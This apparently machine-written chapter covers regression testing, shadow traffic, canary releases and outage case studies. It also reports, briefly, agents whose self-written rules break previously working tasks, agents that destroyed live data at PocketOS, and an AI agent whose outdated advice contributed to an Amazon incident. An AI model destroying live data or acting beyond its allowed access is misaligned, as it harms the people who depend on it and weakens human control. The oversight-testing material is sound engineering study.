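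Running the same test suite on the old and new versions shows whether the change made anything worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends doing this before any change to a language model's prompt reaches users. In its experiments, additions meant to improve prompts had different effects on different tasks, such as producing valid JSON, citing sources and following instructions. An average over the whole suite can hide a loss on one kind of task behind a gain on another, so the team should compare scores for each kind.

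### Recorded and mirrored requests

Nobody can think of everything users will do. AWS's *Mirror production traffic to test environment with VPC Traffic Mirroring* gives this as a reason to use real traffic alongside scripted requests. The team can record requests and replay them later, or mirror them by sending a copy of each one to the test environment as it arrives.

With a recording, the team can run the same input through the old version, the new version and every later fix. Mirrored traffic is more current and includes requests from, say, a phone app released this morning. But if a mirrored request causes a crash, the team can replay that request only if they saved it.

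The database branch should also contain the data as it was when the recording started. Otherwise, some requests will refer to orders that don't exist yet or that the customer has already cancelled. OpenSearch's *Replay captured traffic*, the documentation for a tool that moves data between search systems, has a similar rule. Replay should begin only after the tool has finished migrating the snapshot, or old and new changes may arrive in the wrong order.

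### Comparing the old and new versions

A written test includes the expected answer, but a copied request doesn't. In a shadow run, the old version supplies the answer for comparison:

1. The pipeline takes a request from the recording or the mirror. If the request is live, the live system answers the user as usual.
2. It sends the request to one copy running the old version and another running the new version.
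3. It holds back anything that either copy tries to write or send outside.
4. It compares the two responses field by field, and no user sees either of them.
5. It counts the differences in each field over all requests.

Two copies of the same version can also give different responses. A response may contain the current time or a random number, or depend on which of two processes finishes first. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool the company built to separate this variation from faults. Diffy sends each request to three instances. The candidate runs the new code, and the primary and secondary run the old code. Differences between the primary and secondary show how much responses vary when the code is the same.

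Twitter gives the example of a response that contains a random true-or-false value. The two old instances agree on half of the requests by chance, and the candidate differs from them on half of those. Reporting a fault whenever only the candidate differed would therefore raise a false alarm on 25% of requests. Diffy instead compares how often the instances disagree. The two old instances disagree on about 50% of requests, and so do the primary and the candidate, so Diffy ignores the difference.

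For the web service, 10,000 requests might give these counts:

| Field in the response | Old version differs from old | New version differs from old | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of response | 10,000 | 10,000 | Ordinary variation |
| Delivery estimate | 410 | 428 | Ordinary variation |
| Order total | 0 | 37 | A fault, unless the change was meant to alter totals |

The comparison can miss errors in the time field. That field differs on every request, so the counts would be the same even if the new version used the wrong time zone. The team needs a separate rule for such fields, for example that the time must be within a second of the real one. The comparison also treats the old version as correct. This works well for changes that should not alter responses, but if an agent is repairing wrong order totals, somebody has to check that the totals changed only where they should.

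The comparison should cover response times and changes to stored data as well as the responses themselves, as the engineer Pavan Adharapurapu says in Google's podcast episode *Client-Transparent Migrations*. Two versions might both reject an update with the same error, even though one changed the record before checking the user's credentials. The stored data to compare includes billing records and usage limits, because customers eventually notice errors in those too. For the pool change, the responses should stay the same while response times at busy hours improve.

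Some differences affect only the program that receives the response. Adharapurapu gives the example of extra white space in JSON, which the format allows but which can break a badly written customer application. A comparison that ignores white space would miss the change, and the server might never record an error.

### Holding back writes or letting them happen

Suppose a customer places an order and then asks for its status. If the pipeline holds back the new version's write, the order doesn't exist in the copy's database, and the status request returns "not found", which looks like a fault in the new version. If the copy reads from the live database, it finds the order that the old version stored, so the status request succeeds even if the new version would have stored the order incorrectly.

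Diffy avoids this problem by ignoring POST, PUT and DELETE requests, which normally change data, unless the user turns them on (project page, Twitter's *diffy*). This is safe, but it leaves out the requests that could do the most damage.

GitHub's guidance on agentic workflows, in which a language model responds to events in a repository, offers two ways to test an agent's writes. *Safe Rollout* recommends starting with reports only, then previewing the writes, then making them on a safe target if necessary, and only then allowing them on the live system. GitHub calls the preview "staged mode", although it doesn't involve a staging environment. *Staged Mode* explains that the agent does all its work, but GitHub skips each write and shows what it would have contained, such as the title, text and labels of a new issue.

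A preview is usually enough if you mainly doubt whether the agent makes sensible decisions, but it doesn't test whether writing the change would work. For example, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that previewing a change to Jira, a task-tracking service, doesn't require credentials or send a request, so a preview wouldn't reveal an expired credential.

Previews also interrupt sequences of actions. An agent can specify that one action must wait for another to succeed. For example, a comment announcing that an update is complete can wait for the update. GitHub doesn't count a previewed update as a success, so the comment action never runs. This resembles the web service's missing order, except that GitHub stops the sequence instead of continuing with a false state.

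GitHub's "shadow evaluation" lets the writes happen, but on a target outside production. GitHub recommends it when the team needs to test permissions, simultaneous runs or protection against duplicates, or wants to inspect the actual results. GitHub's *TrialOps* describes one way to do this, using a command that creates a temporary private repository, runs the workflow there and can delete the repository afterwards. GitHub also advises saving each prediction when the agent makes it, because predictions reconstructed later from logs are unreliable evidence for a comparison.

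The equivalent for the web service is to give the new version its own database branch. Diffy runs three instances, and each needs its own branch. If they shared one, after the first instance deleted an order, the other two would report that the order was missing.

Data in separate branches still diverges from the recording. The live system may have numbered an order 7001, while the copy numbers it 7002, so a recorded request for order 7001 fails. The replay tool has to translate such numbers. One wrong write can also affect every later request from the same customer, so a hundred differences may have a single cause. The earliest difference for each customer is usually the best place to start.

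Google avoids real writes during replay by finding a layer that the change doesn't affect, often the database, and capturing the messages sent to it. If the old and new versions would send the database the same instructions, the new version probably changes the data correctly. This comparison doesn't test how the database responds, so it can miss a write that the database would refuse.

### What copied traffic leaves out

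Copied traffic contains users' reactions to the old version. If the new version returns an error, a real customer might press the button three more times. The test never sends those extra requests, because the copied traffic continues with whatever the customer did after the old version succeeded.

The same limit applies to advice from a language model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployments for high-risk clinical uses, where the system records the model's outputs but nobody acts on them at first. This can reveal factual errors without putting patients at risk, but it can't show whether doctors would misunderstand the advice or trust it too much, because they haven't used it. For features that directly influence what users do, the paper suggests a limited release with monitoring and stopping rules set in advance.

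A shadow run can also miss the load that the new version would put on other services. Suppose the new version checks a stock service three times per order instead of once, and customers place 100 orders a second. After release, the stock service would receive 300 calls a second instead of 100. If a stub answers those calls during the trial, the real stock service receives none of them. If the copy calls the real service instead, the service would receive 400 calls a second, 300 from the copy and 100 from the live version. That is more than it would receive after release, and the extra load could slow down real orders.

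### How many clean requests are enough

Suppose each request has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After n clean requests, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a service with 10 million requests a day, the limits are:

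| Clean requests | Failure rate could still be | Failures a day could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 200 |

The same formula shows how long to test for a rare fault. A fault that affects 1 request in 50,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 150,000 requests. The live service handles about 116 requests a second, so it reaches that number in 22 minutes. But a copy with two instances instead of 40 can handle only about 5% of the traffic, so it would take more than seven hours.

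The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and typical of future traffic. Three thousand requests from one customer's script may provide little more evidence than a single request, and replaying them ten times doesn't provide as much evidence as 30,000 independent requests. A fault that appears only during monthly billing could also go undetected through millions of requests from the middle of the month.

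The team also has to be able to detect the failure. If the old version already fails on 1 request in 1,000, 150,000 requests produce about 150 ordinary failures, give or take 12. A new fault that affects 1 request in 50,000 adds about three, too few to notice in the total. The team would have to group failures by cause to find it.

### When the changed part is a language model

A language model can pass a test and then fail it with nothing changed, so a single result may be luck. Huo and colleagues therefore argue that developers should often judge a model by how its results vary over many runs, and *AgentAssay* (2026) makes the same point about regression tests.

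GitHub's trial command can repeat a workflow, and its documentation gives an example with three runs. Three runs may show that an agent is erratic, but they are too few to detect a modest decline. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes all three runs 73% of the time. If a change lowers its success rate to 80%, it still passes all three 51% of the time. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting this decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 200 runs of each version.

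Few teams will run every task 200 times for each small edit. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires much less computation, for agents that write their own rules. The harness scores the agent's work after each turn. When the scores stop improving or fall, and a closer check confirms a problem, the agent receives a notice and can write a rule meant to prevent the problem. The rule applies provisionally while a separate program, which the agent can't edit, decides whether to keep it.

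This program replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, which have some scores that the rule mustn't make worse. It scores each replay from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and used its tools correctly. The rule stays only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and lowers no score in any session by 0.05 or more.

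Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs, covering four language models and three families of benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules based on replay, and 211 of those (55%) fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A test that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

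That is good evidence that agents' changes need testing for more than the fault they were meant to fix, but 55% isn't the rate at which agents' rules cause harm. With at most two protected sessions, the harness could easily miss damage elsewhere. Random variation could also have made harmless rules look harmful, because the harness compares each replay only with the original session. It doesn't also replay the session under the old rules, which is what Diffy's secondary instance would do. Five measures and five sessions allow up to 25 comparisons. If chance produced a large enough fall in 2% of comparisons, a harness making all 25 would reject about 40% of harmless rules.

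When replay isn't possible, the harness checks the next three sessions instead and uses no protected sessions. By default, the earlier failure rate is set to 100%, so even one of the three sessions without the failure counts as an improvement. If the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions, a useless rule has a 7 in 8 chance of passing. The harness didn't reject any rules on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay wasn't available.

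Agents with the harness had higher average task scores in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The larger of those two gains was from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test agents that kept every rule without checking it, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the checks. The harness also made runs 1.7 to 7 times slower, mainly because the agent waited for its work to be scored.

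Rules that pass individually can still hurt performance together. In one series of tasks, an agent using the harness did slightly better at first than one without it, but slightly worse by the last quarter. The number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and each had passed its own test. The harness retests the whole set on saved failures, but the decline was spread thinly over many other tasks.

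### Recording the load that agents create

Agents also make unusual demands on the servers that run language models. One task can require hundreds of calls, with a longer prompt each time and pauses while tools run. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, describe how a team at IBM and Red Hat tests such servers in five stages:

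1. Small-scale testing checks that the model works on a few processors.
2. Workload capture runs real agents on benchmark tasks and records every call in full.
3. Sizing replays the recording at increasing load to find how much hardware the service needs.
4. Pre-production runs real agents on the complete system and compares their success with the previous version's.
5. Production monitoring watches live traffic after release, because no recording fully matches it.

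Replay gives a much steadier load than running the agents again. Gretz and colleagues recorded 40 sessions from each of two benchmarks, then replayed the recordings and repeated the tasks from scratch. They measured input in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. In 95% of sessions, the replay used at most 1.18 times as many input tokens as the recording, while the corresponding figure for repeated tasks was as high as 4.98.

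Replay is steady partly because it restricts what the model can do. The model writes new replies, but the replay software reuses recorded tool results and, where it can, makes the model choose the same tool as before. This is useful for measuring load but shows little about whether the model would finish the task, so pre-production uses real agents.

When the team deployed four language models, the test results depended heavily on which recorded traffic they used. Public recordings of other organisations' traffic were good enough for choosing initial settings. But with recordings made on the team's own models, the servers handled only about half as many simultaneous sessions before performance declined than with the public ones, and throughput was about 60% as high. If live traffic resembled the team's own recordings, a company that had planned its hardware from the public ones would need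 about 1.7 times as many processors as it had planned.

The team's recordings also revealed a routing fault. The router tended to send each request to a server that had already processed the same opening text, which saves work. In Terminal-Bench, every session begins with the same long instructions, so the router sent most sessions to a few servers and left the others almost idle. The fault did not appear in one set of public recordings because its sessions shared no opening text. The team fixed the imbalance before release by correcting the router's token counts.

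Longer replays weren't always more thorough. Gretz and colleagues recorded which parts of the server's Python code ran during 24 test runs. Extending one kind of replay from 20 minutes to an hour reached 33 new statements but missed 32 that the shorter run had reached. None of the 24 runs used the code that moves saved data from ordinary memory back to the graphics processors, so the team wrote an artificial workload to reach it. These measurements show only whether code ran, not whether it worked correctly.

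After release, the team compared its four recordings with about 2.2 million requests from four days of typical agent traffic. All four recordings were closer to this traffic than the public recording was in input and output length, but none matched it. The comparison didn't cover the content of the requests, and the team evaluated its own tools, so other organisations may see smaller gains.

The agent's pool change should do well in a shadow run. The responses match, waits for a free connection get shorter, and 150,000 requests can pass without an error. The two new instances together open 100 connections. Even if the primary and the secondary each ran two instances with pools of 20 against the same database server, the total would be 180, well below the limit of 1,000.

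## Effects that appear only in the live system

The pool change has passed every pre-merge check, so the team merges it and starts releasing it to the 40 live instances. Any problem that first appears now is a runtime effect, a consequence of the change interacting with live load, data, timing or dependencies.

Runtime effects are easiest to sort by the difference between the copy and the live system that hides them.

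| Difference | A fault it can hide | Could a better copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 40 pools together exceed the database's limit | Yes, with 40 instances or a proportionally lower limit |
| Data | A generated file grows too large for the program that reads it | Yes, with live data and every program that uses it |
| Elapsed time | A slow leak fills the memory after a week | Usually, with a longer trial or an altered clock |
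| Version mix | Old instances can't read what new ones write | Yes, with one old and one new instance |
| Code paths never exercised | New code crashes on a setting that nobody has used yet | Only if somebody supplies the input that triggers it |
| Outside dependencies | A payment company becomes slow | Partly, because a stub imitates only the failures somebody expects |
| Feedback | Retries keep a service overloaded | Yes, with realistic limits, clients that retry and a deliberate overload |

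### Scale: the pool change meets 40 instances

When k of the 40 instances run the new version, those k hold 50 connections each and the others hold 20. The total is

50k + 20(40 − k) = 800 + 30k.

| Changed instances | Connections | Within the limit of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 830 | Yes |
| 6 | 980 | Yes |
| 7 | 1,010 | No |
| 40 | 2,000 | No |

A trial on one live instance would therefore pass too, with 170 connections to spare. The database runs short of connections only when the release reaches the seventh instance, which needs 10 more than are left.

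The outcome depends on whether an instance can start with a partly filled pool. Suppose the release tool stops each old instance before starting its replacement. If an instance must open all 50 connections before accepting requests, the seventh never starts and the release stalls with 39 instances working. If an instance can run with fewer, the seventh starts with 40 connections, and each later one gets only the 20 freed by the instance it replaces. The release then reaches all 40 instances, but 33 of them have no more connections than before, and the database has no free connections. The problem may go unnoticed until an engineer can't log in to the database to fix something else.

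Multiplying the number of instances by the pool size would have exposed the fault before the merge, and it also helps in choosing a safer pool size. With the current 40 instances, pools of 25 would use all 1,000 connections and leave none for maintenance, while pools of 24 would use 960. The calculation should use the largest number of instances the live system permits, because at the policy limit of 50, even the old pools of 20 would use all 1,000 connections.

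A copy with two instances could also have caught the fault if the team had reduced the database's limit along with everything else. The copy has one-twentieth of the live instances, so its database should accept one-twentieth of the connections, or 50. The old version opens 40 and passes, and the new one tries to open 100 and fails. Reducing limits this way works for loads that grow in proportion to the number of instances, but some loads grow faster. If every instance keeps a link to every other, two instances need one link and 40 need 780.

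### Data: Cloudflare's oversized file

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, disrupted a large part of the traffic it carries for customers. The company's post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025), traces the failure through three programs.

Cloudflare gives each request a score for how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that calculates the score reads a list of the request traits, called features, that it should use. A database query regenerates this list every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends the result to all its machines. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name but didn't specify the database. That had been harmless because the account running the query could see only one database. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began letting accounts see the underlying tables in another database, and the query started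 returning extra rows.

The software that routes customers' traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The enlarged file had more than 200, and the software failed instead of rejecting the file. Cloudflare doesn't fully explain in its post how the file passed the limit. It writes that the file doubled in size and also that the rows "more than" doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06.

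The permission change could easily have passed a test in a copy of the database, because the permissions did what Cloudflare intended. To reveal the fault, the copy would have needed the underlying tables, the query that generates the file and the routing software that reads it. Building such a copy is possible in principle, but somebody would have to know that a permission on one system could change the size of a file on another.

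The checks on a pull request would also have missed the bad file, because a program generated it after the merge and it never appeared in a diff. The program that generates such a file should check it before sending it out, and the program that reads it should keep the last good version if the new one is invalid. Cloudflare has said it will treat its own generated files as cautiously as files from users.

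The failure was also hard to diagnose. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good file when it ran on an old one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no errors, so monitoring that counts only errors would have missed their problem. Their requests all received a bot score of zero, so any customer who blocked bots would also have blocked many real visitors.

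### Elapsed time and mixed versions

Suppose a new version of the web service leaks 10 MB of memory an hour, and each instance has 2 GB to spare. In a 20-minute trial it leaks about 3 MB, which nobody would notice. The live instances run out of memory after about 200 hours, or just over eight days, and they run out at about the same time because they all started on the same day. If the team releases new software every few days, each release restarts the instances and hides the leak until a holiday week without releases.

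A longer trial would reveal this leak. If the leak depends on the number of requests rather than on elapsed time, the pipeline can send a week's requests in one night. The pipeline can also move the copy's clock forward to test what happens when a certificate expires in March.

Other faults are race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, describes one that disrupted Amazon's cloud in October 2025. A race in the automation that manages Amazon's DNS records erased the regional address of DynamoDB, a database service that many others depend on. A copy might run the same automation for months without the operations finishing in the order that triggers the fault. Testers can find it sooner by deliberately delaying one operation and then the other.

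Version mix causes trouble because a gradual release runs old and new software side by side. Suppose the new version of the web service marks some orders `part-shipped`, a status that the old version doesn't recognise. Two new instances in a copy understand each other perfectly. In the live system, a new instance may write an order that an old instance has to read. If a proportion p of the instances is new and each request goes to a random instance, the chance of this happening for any write followed by a read is

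p(1 − p).

With one new instance in 40, this is 2.4%. It rises to 25% when half the instances are new, then falls to zero when the release is complete. A team that ignores a few early errors may see them increase and then disappear. The errors return if the team goes back to the old version, because the database still contains orders with the new status. This is one of the easiest runtime effects to test for, since the copy already has two instances and only one needs to run the new version.

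### Code paths never exercised: Google's blank policy

Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 began with code that Google had released carefully two weeks earlier. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report, which describes the sequence of events.

A Google program called Service Control checks whether each incoming request has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code never ran. Only a particular change to the quota policies would trigger it, and nobody made one during the release.

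On 12 June at about 10:45 Pacific time, somebody inserted a policy with unintended blank fields. Quotas are global, so Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control then ran the new code everywhere and crashed when it tried to use a missing value. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The code had an off switch, which they finished applying within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but the largest took longer. When the Service Control processes in us-central1 restarted together, they overloaded the database that holds the policies, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

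From outside, the outage looked like several faults. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the company's network monitoring, reports that some requests to the fitness service Fitbit timed out or returned server errors, while identical requests from other regions succeeded. Requests to Spotify mostly returned permission errors.

Google released the code in stages, but this gave very little protection because the policy that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. The code would also have passed a trial in an exact copy of Google's whole system on 29 May, because no policy in that copy would have reached the new code. CrowdStrike's sensor had a similar fault that stayed hidden for five months, until a rule made the sensor read a missing value.

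Google claims in its report that the fault would have shown up in staging if the new code had been behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for chosen projects or regions. That is plausible but not certain, because the crash required a policy with blank fields as well as the new code, and staging may not have had such a policy. A flag would at least have limited the damage if the bad policy had arrived while the feature was on in only a few regions.

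A pipeline can look for such gaps by recording which new lines run during the trial and requesting tests for those that don't. That would have drawn attention to Google's quota check. But a line can run correctly on a complete policy and crash on an incomplete one, so the tests should also leave each field blank in turn. For a policy with ten fields, that takes only ten more tests.

Google also promised to send global data out in steps, with time to detect problems. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks what new faults this might create. If regions apply different quotas for an hour, the inconsistency could cause a later outage. This is a good objection, and the inconsistency is another case of version mix, with two versions of the data instead of the code.

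### Outside dependencies

Suppose an agent makes the web service look up a delivery estimate from another company before confirming each order. In the copy, a stub stands in for the other company's service and answers at once. In the live system, the web service can't confirm orders when the other company's service is down, unless somebody has written code to continue without the estimate. Without that code, if the other company's service works 99.9% of the time, orders can't be confirmed for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

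A failure in the live system may have a cause several layers below anything the team can see. On 20 August 2026, planned maintenance on fibre-optic cables reduced the network capacity between Google's data centres in Oregon. Automatic rerouting then failed to spread the traffic properly, according to Google Cloud's incident report (2026). The congestion slowed the systems that store data and check identities, disrupting dozens of dependent products for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A customer's application could have failed that morning without any change by its own team, and a customer who had released a change at 07:55 would probably have blamed that change.

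A copy can test how a service handles some failures in another company's service. The pipeline can make the stub return an error, answer after 30 seconds, or accept the connection and never answer. The last failure often does the most damage because each waiting request holds one of the calling service's connections or threads. But the pipeline tests only the failures that somebody has thought of, and no copy can show what the other company will change later.

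### Feedback: failures that outlast their cause

In a metastable failure, a brief disturbance causes a system to fail, and the system does not recover when the disturbance ends. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) and noted that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

The commonest kind is a retry storm. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate it with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700:

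1. Some background work slows the service, and its capacity falls to 600 requests a second. Users still send 700, so the queue grows by 100 every second.
2. Soon the wait is longer than the clients' time limit. Each client gives up and sends its request again, so 700 requests become 1,400.
3. The background work ends and capacity returns to 1,000. But the service still receives 1,400 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing and clients keep timing out.

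The service is now busy all the time but does almost no useful work, because most of its answers go to clients that have stopped waiting. Fixing the original cause doesn't help, because if every request still arrives twice, the queue can't shrink until users send fewer than 500 new requests a second.

The example also shows who is at risk. Let L be the users' demand, C the service's capacity, and a the number of times a client sends each request when the service is slow. The service works normally as long as L < C, but it can get stuck if

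L < C < aL.

Huang and colleagues call this condition the vulnerable state. The service is vulnerable at 700 requests a second but would recover unaided at 400. Companies mostly accept the risk because avoiding it is expensive. In another of the paper's examples, a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of the traffic, so together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 reach the database.

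Retries also multiply when one service calls another. If three services in a chain each try three times, one failing request at the top can produce 27 at the bottom. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a measurement in which default retry settings raised resource use to more than ten times normal.

#### A queue limit that decides whether a service recovers

A one-line configuration edit, such as one that lengthens a queue, can leave a service stuck after a surge in demand has ended. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a service that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client waits 5 seconds for an answer and retries up to five times. They raised demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The service recovered when its queue could hold 35 requests, but stayed stuck for the remaining half-hour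 when the queue could hold 150.

The likely reason is the time a full queue takes to clear. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers in time. A queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so every client at the back gives up and sends its request again before it is answered.

Suppose an agent sees the service rejecting requests at busy times because its queue is full, and proposes raising the queue limit from 35 to 150. The edit changes only a data value, which the agent is allowed to do. In a trial at normal load, the two versions behave identically. In a trial with a short burst, the new version looks better because it rejects fewer requests. Testers would find the fault only if they overloaded the service for several minutes and then checked whether it recovered.

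Copied traffic doesn't react to slow responses, so this trial needs artificial clients with the same time limits and retry rules as the real ones. The trial should push demand above capacity, hold it there, and then return it to normal. The change should pass only if response times recover within a set period.

Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom have worked at AWS, consider it infeasible to find these weaknesses by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of settings and loads. They start with a mathematical model that takes seconds per analysis, check its predictions in a simulation that takes minutes, and then run an emulation for hours on real infrastructure. They stress-test the actual service with only the most suspicious settings. The models are approximate. In one comparison, retries made up a 20% higher fraction of requests in the emulation than in the simulation, and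 the team hadn't yet found out why.

#### Reducing the danger

A common remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. Adding a random amount to each wait keeps thousands of clients from retrying at the same moment. According to Google's report, Service Control lacked randomized backoff, so the restarting processes overloaded the policy database.

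*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30, with clients resending each unanswered request every four steps. The server recovered from a mild surge, but a severe one left a backlog that grew without limit. Backoff eliminated the failure but imposed longer waits. Serving original requests before retries could also eliminate it, without those waits.

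The same paper criticises the usual practice of defining metastable failure as lasting overload. In a metastable failure at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers instead kept rising and falling. Each part of such a system reacts sensibly to a disturbance, but its reaction disturbs another part. A team that watches only for long queues could miss this kind of failure.

### Several harmless conditions at once

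Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 combined most of these differences. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July through a fix that it released in stages over several weeks. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

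In November, North American traffic reached its daily peak when planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use and traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and without the defect the servers would have handled the load. About 14% of the capacity was missing, which alone would raise the load on each remaining server by about 16% if traffic spread evenly.

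The defect made parts of the software wait for one another until a server stopped responding. The system then moved that server's traffic to others, which failed in turn. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Restarted servers failed again under the backlog of traffic, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours.

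A better test environment might well have exposed the defect. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which quotes the company's preliminary account, the load tests used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. More cores mean more programs competing for the same resource at once, so software that works on a weak machine may still fail on a strong one, although engineers tend to assume it won't.

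### What counts of incidents can and can't show

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 across 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and operators had to reduce load in more than 55% of them.

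About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration or code release, or long-standing software bugs. Around 35% of the incidents involved a surge in demand, and 45% had more than one trigger. Huang and colleagues warn that many reports lacked detail, so they sometimes had to judge whether a failure was metastable. Companies also tend to publish reports only on serious outages.

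These figures suggest that a trial limited to one change under steady load will miss many faults, but they don't show what share of incidents better testing would have prevented. An engineer's error could be a typing mistake that any schema check would catch, or a sound edit that fails only during a surge. To estimate that share, researchers would have to specify, for each incident, a copy that the team could reasonably have built, and judge whether the fault would have appeared in it. Hindsight would inflate the estimate, because anyone who already knows the cause can design a test for it.

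### Whether AI-written changes have caused such outages

None of the published accounts of these large outages blames an AI-written change. Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Hall stresses that the published cause of the DynamoDB outage was a defect in automation, not AI-written code.

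The closest case is a series of failures on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week. Customers couldn't check out or see prices during one outage, which lasted six hours according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* (2026). An internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but Fortune (2026) reports that the reference had disappeared before staff met to discuss the incidents.

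Amazon says publicly that only one incident involved AI and that AI-written code didn't cause it. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If this is right, a record of who wrote the code would list only the engineer, even though the AI influenced the change.

In November 2026, several American banks and the National Security Agency had outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to botched security patches. AI tools had found so many flaws that staff were installing fixes faster than they could test them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its employees with the work. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The article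 doesn't establish whether people or AI wrote the patches, or what information the tools gave the people who approved them.

Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, argues that unread AI code will cause more outages, but concedes that nobody can point to one that AI-written code has caused. That concession doesn't extend to agents acting directly, which have certainly destroyed live data, as at PocketOS. The public record doesn't establish a major outage from a change that an AI wrote, that passed its pre-merge checks, and that then failed in the live system.

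This is weak evidence that such changes are safe. Incident reports usually describe the failure but omit who or what wrote the change, and Amazon's case shows that a company can dispute the AI's role even when its own staff have identified it. A team that wants to know how its agents perform should record, for every release, whether an agent wrote the change, suggested it or supplied the advice behind it, and keep that record with any incident report.

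## Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

No copy reveals every runtime effect, so a careful team expects some faults to get through and releases each change to a small part of the live system first. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team at the company decides in advance which measurements show that a release is working, how fast it proceeds and what happens if a stage fails. A release of new software then goes through these steps:

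1. A canary receives the new version. At Cloudflare, the first users are the company's own employees.
2. For a set period called the bake time, monitoring software compares the canary's errors and response times with health thresholds, which are the worst values the team will accept.
3. If the canary stays within the thresholds, the release moves to a larger group, or wave, and the monitoring continues. Cloudflare starts with customers on its free plan.
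4. If any stage breaks a threshold, the software returns the servers to the old version without waiting for a person.

The thresholds have to apply to the later waves as well as the canary. For example, the pool change would pass a canary on one instance because its fault appears only at the seventh instance.

### How long to watch a canary

Suppose the web service receives 10,000 requests a minute at a busy hour, and a new version fails on 0.5% of the requests it handles. A canary with 2% of the traffic handles 200 requests a minute, so the fault causes about 10 failures in ten minutes. If the new version handled all the traffic, the fault would cause about 500 failures in the same time.

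Some requests fail even when the new version is healthy. If this background error rate is 0.1%, a healthy canary has about 2 failures in ten minutes and a faulty one about 12. These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. If failures are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. The table shows how often a simple rule would make the wrong decision under this distribution.

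| Bake time | Failures expected, healthy | Failures expected, faulty | Roll back at | Healthy versions rolled back | Faulty versions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 failures | 1.8% | 66% |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 12 | 7 failures | 0.5% | 4.6% |
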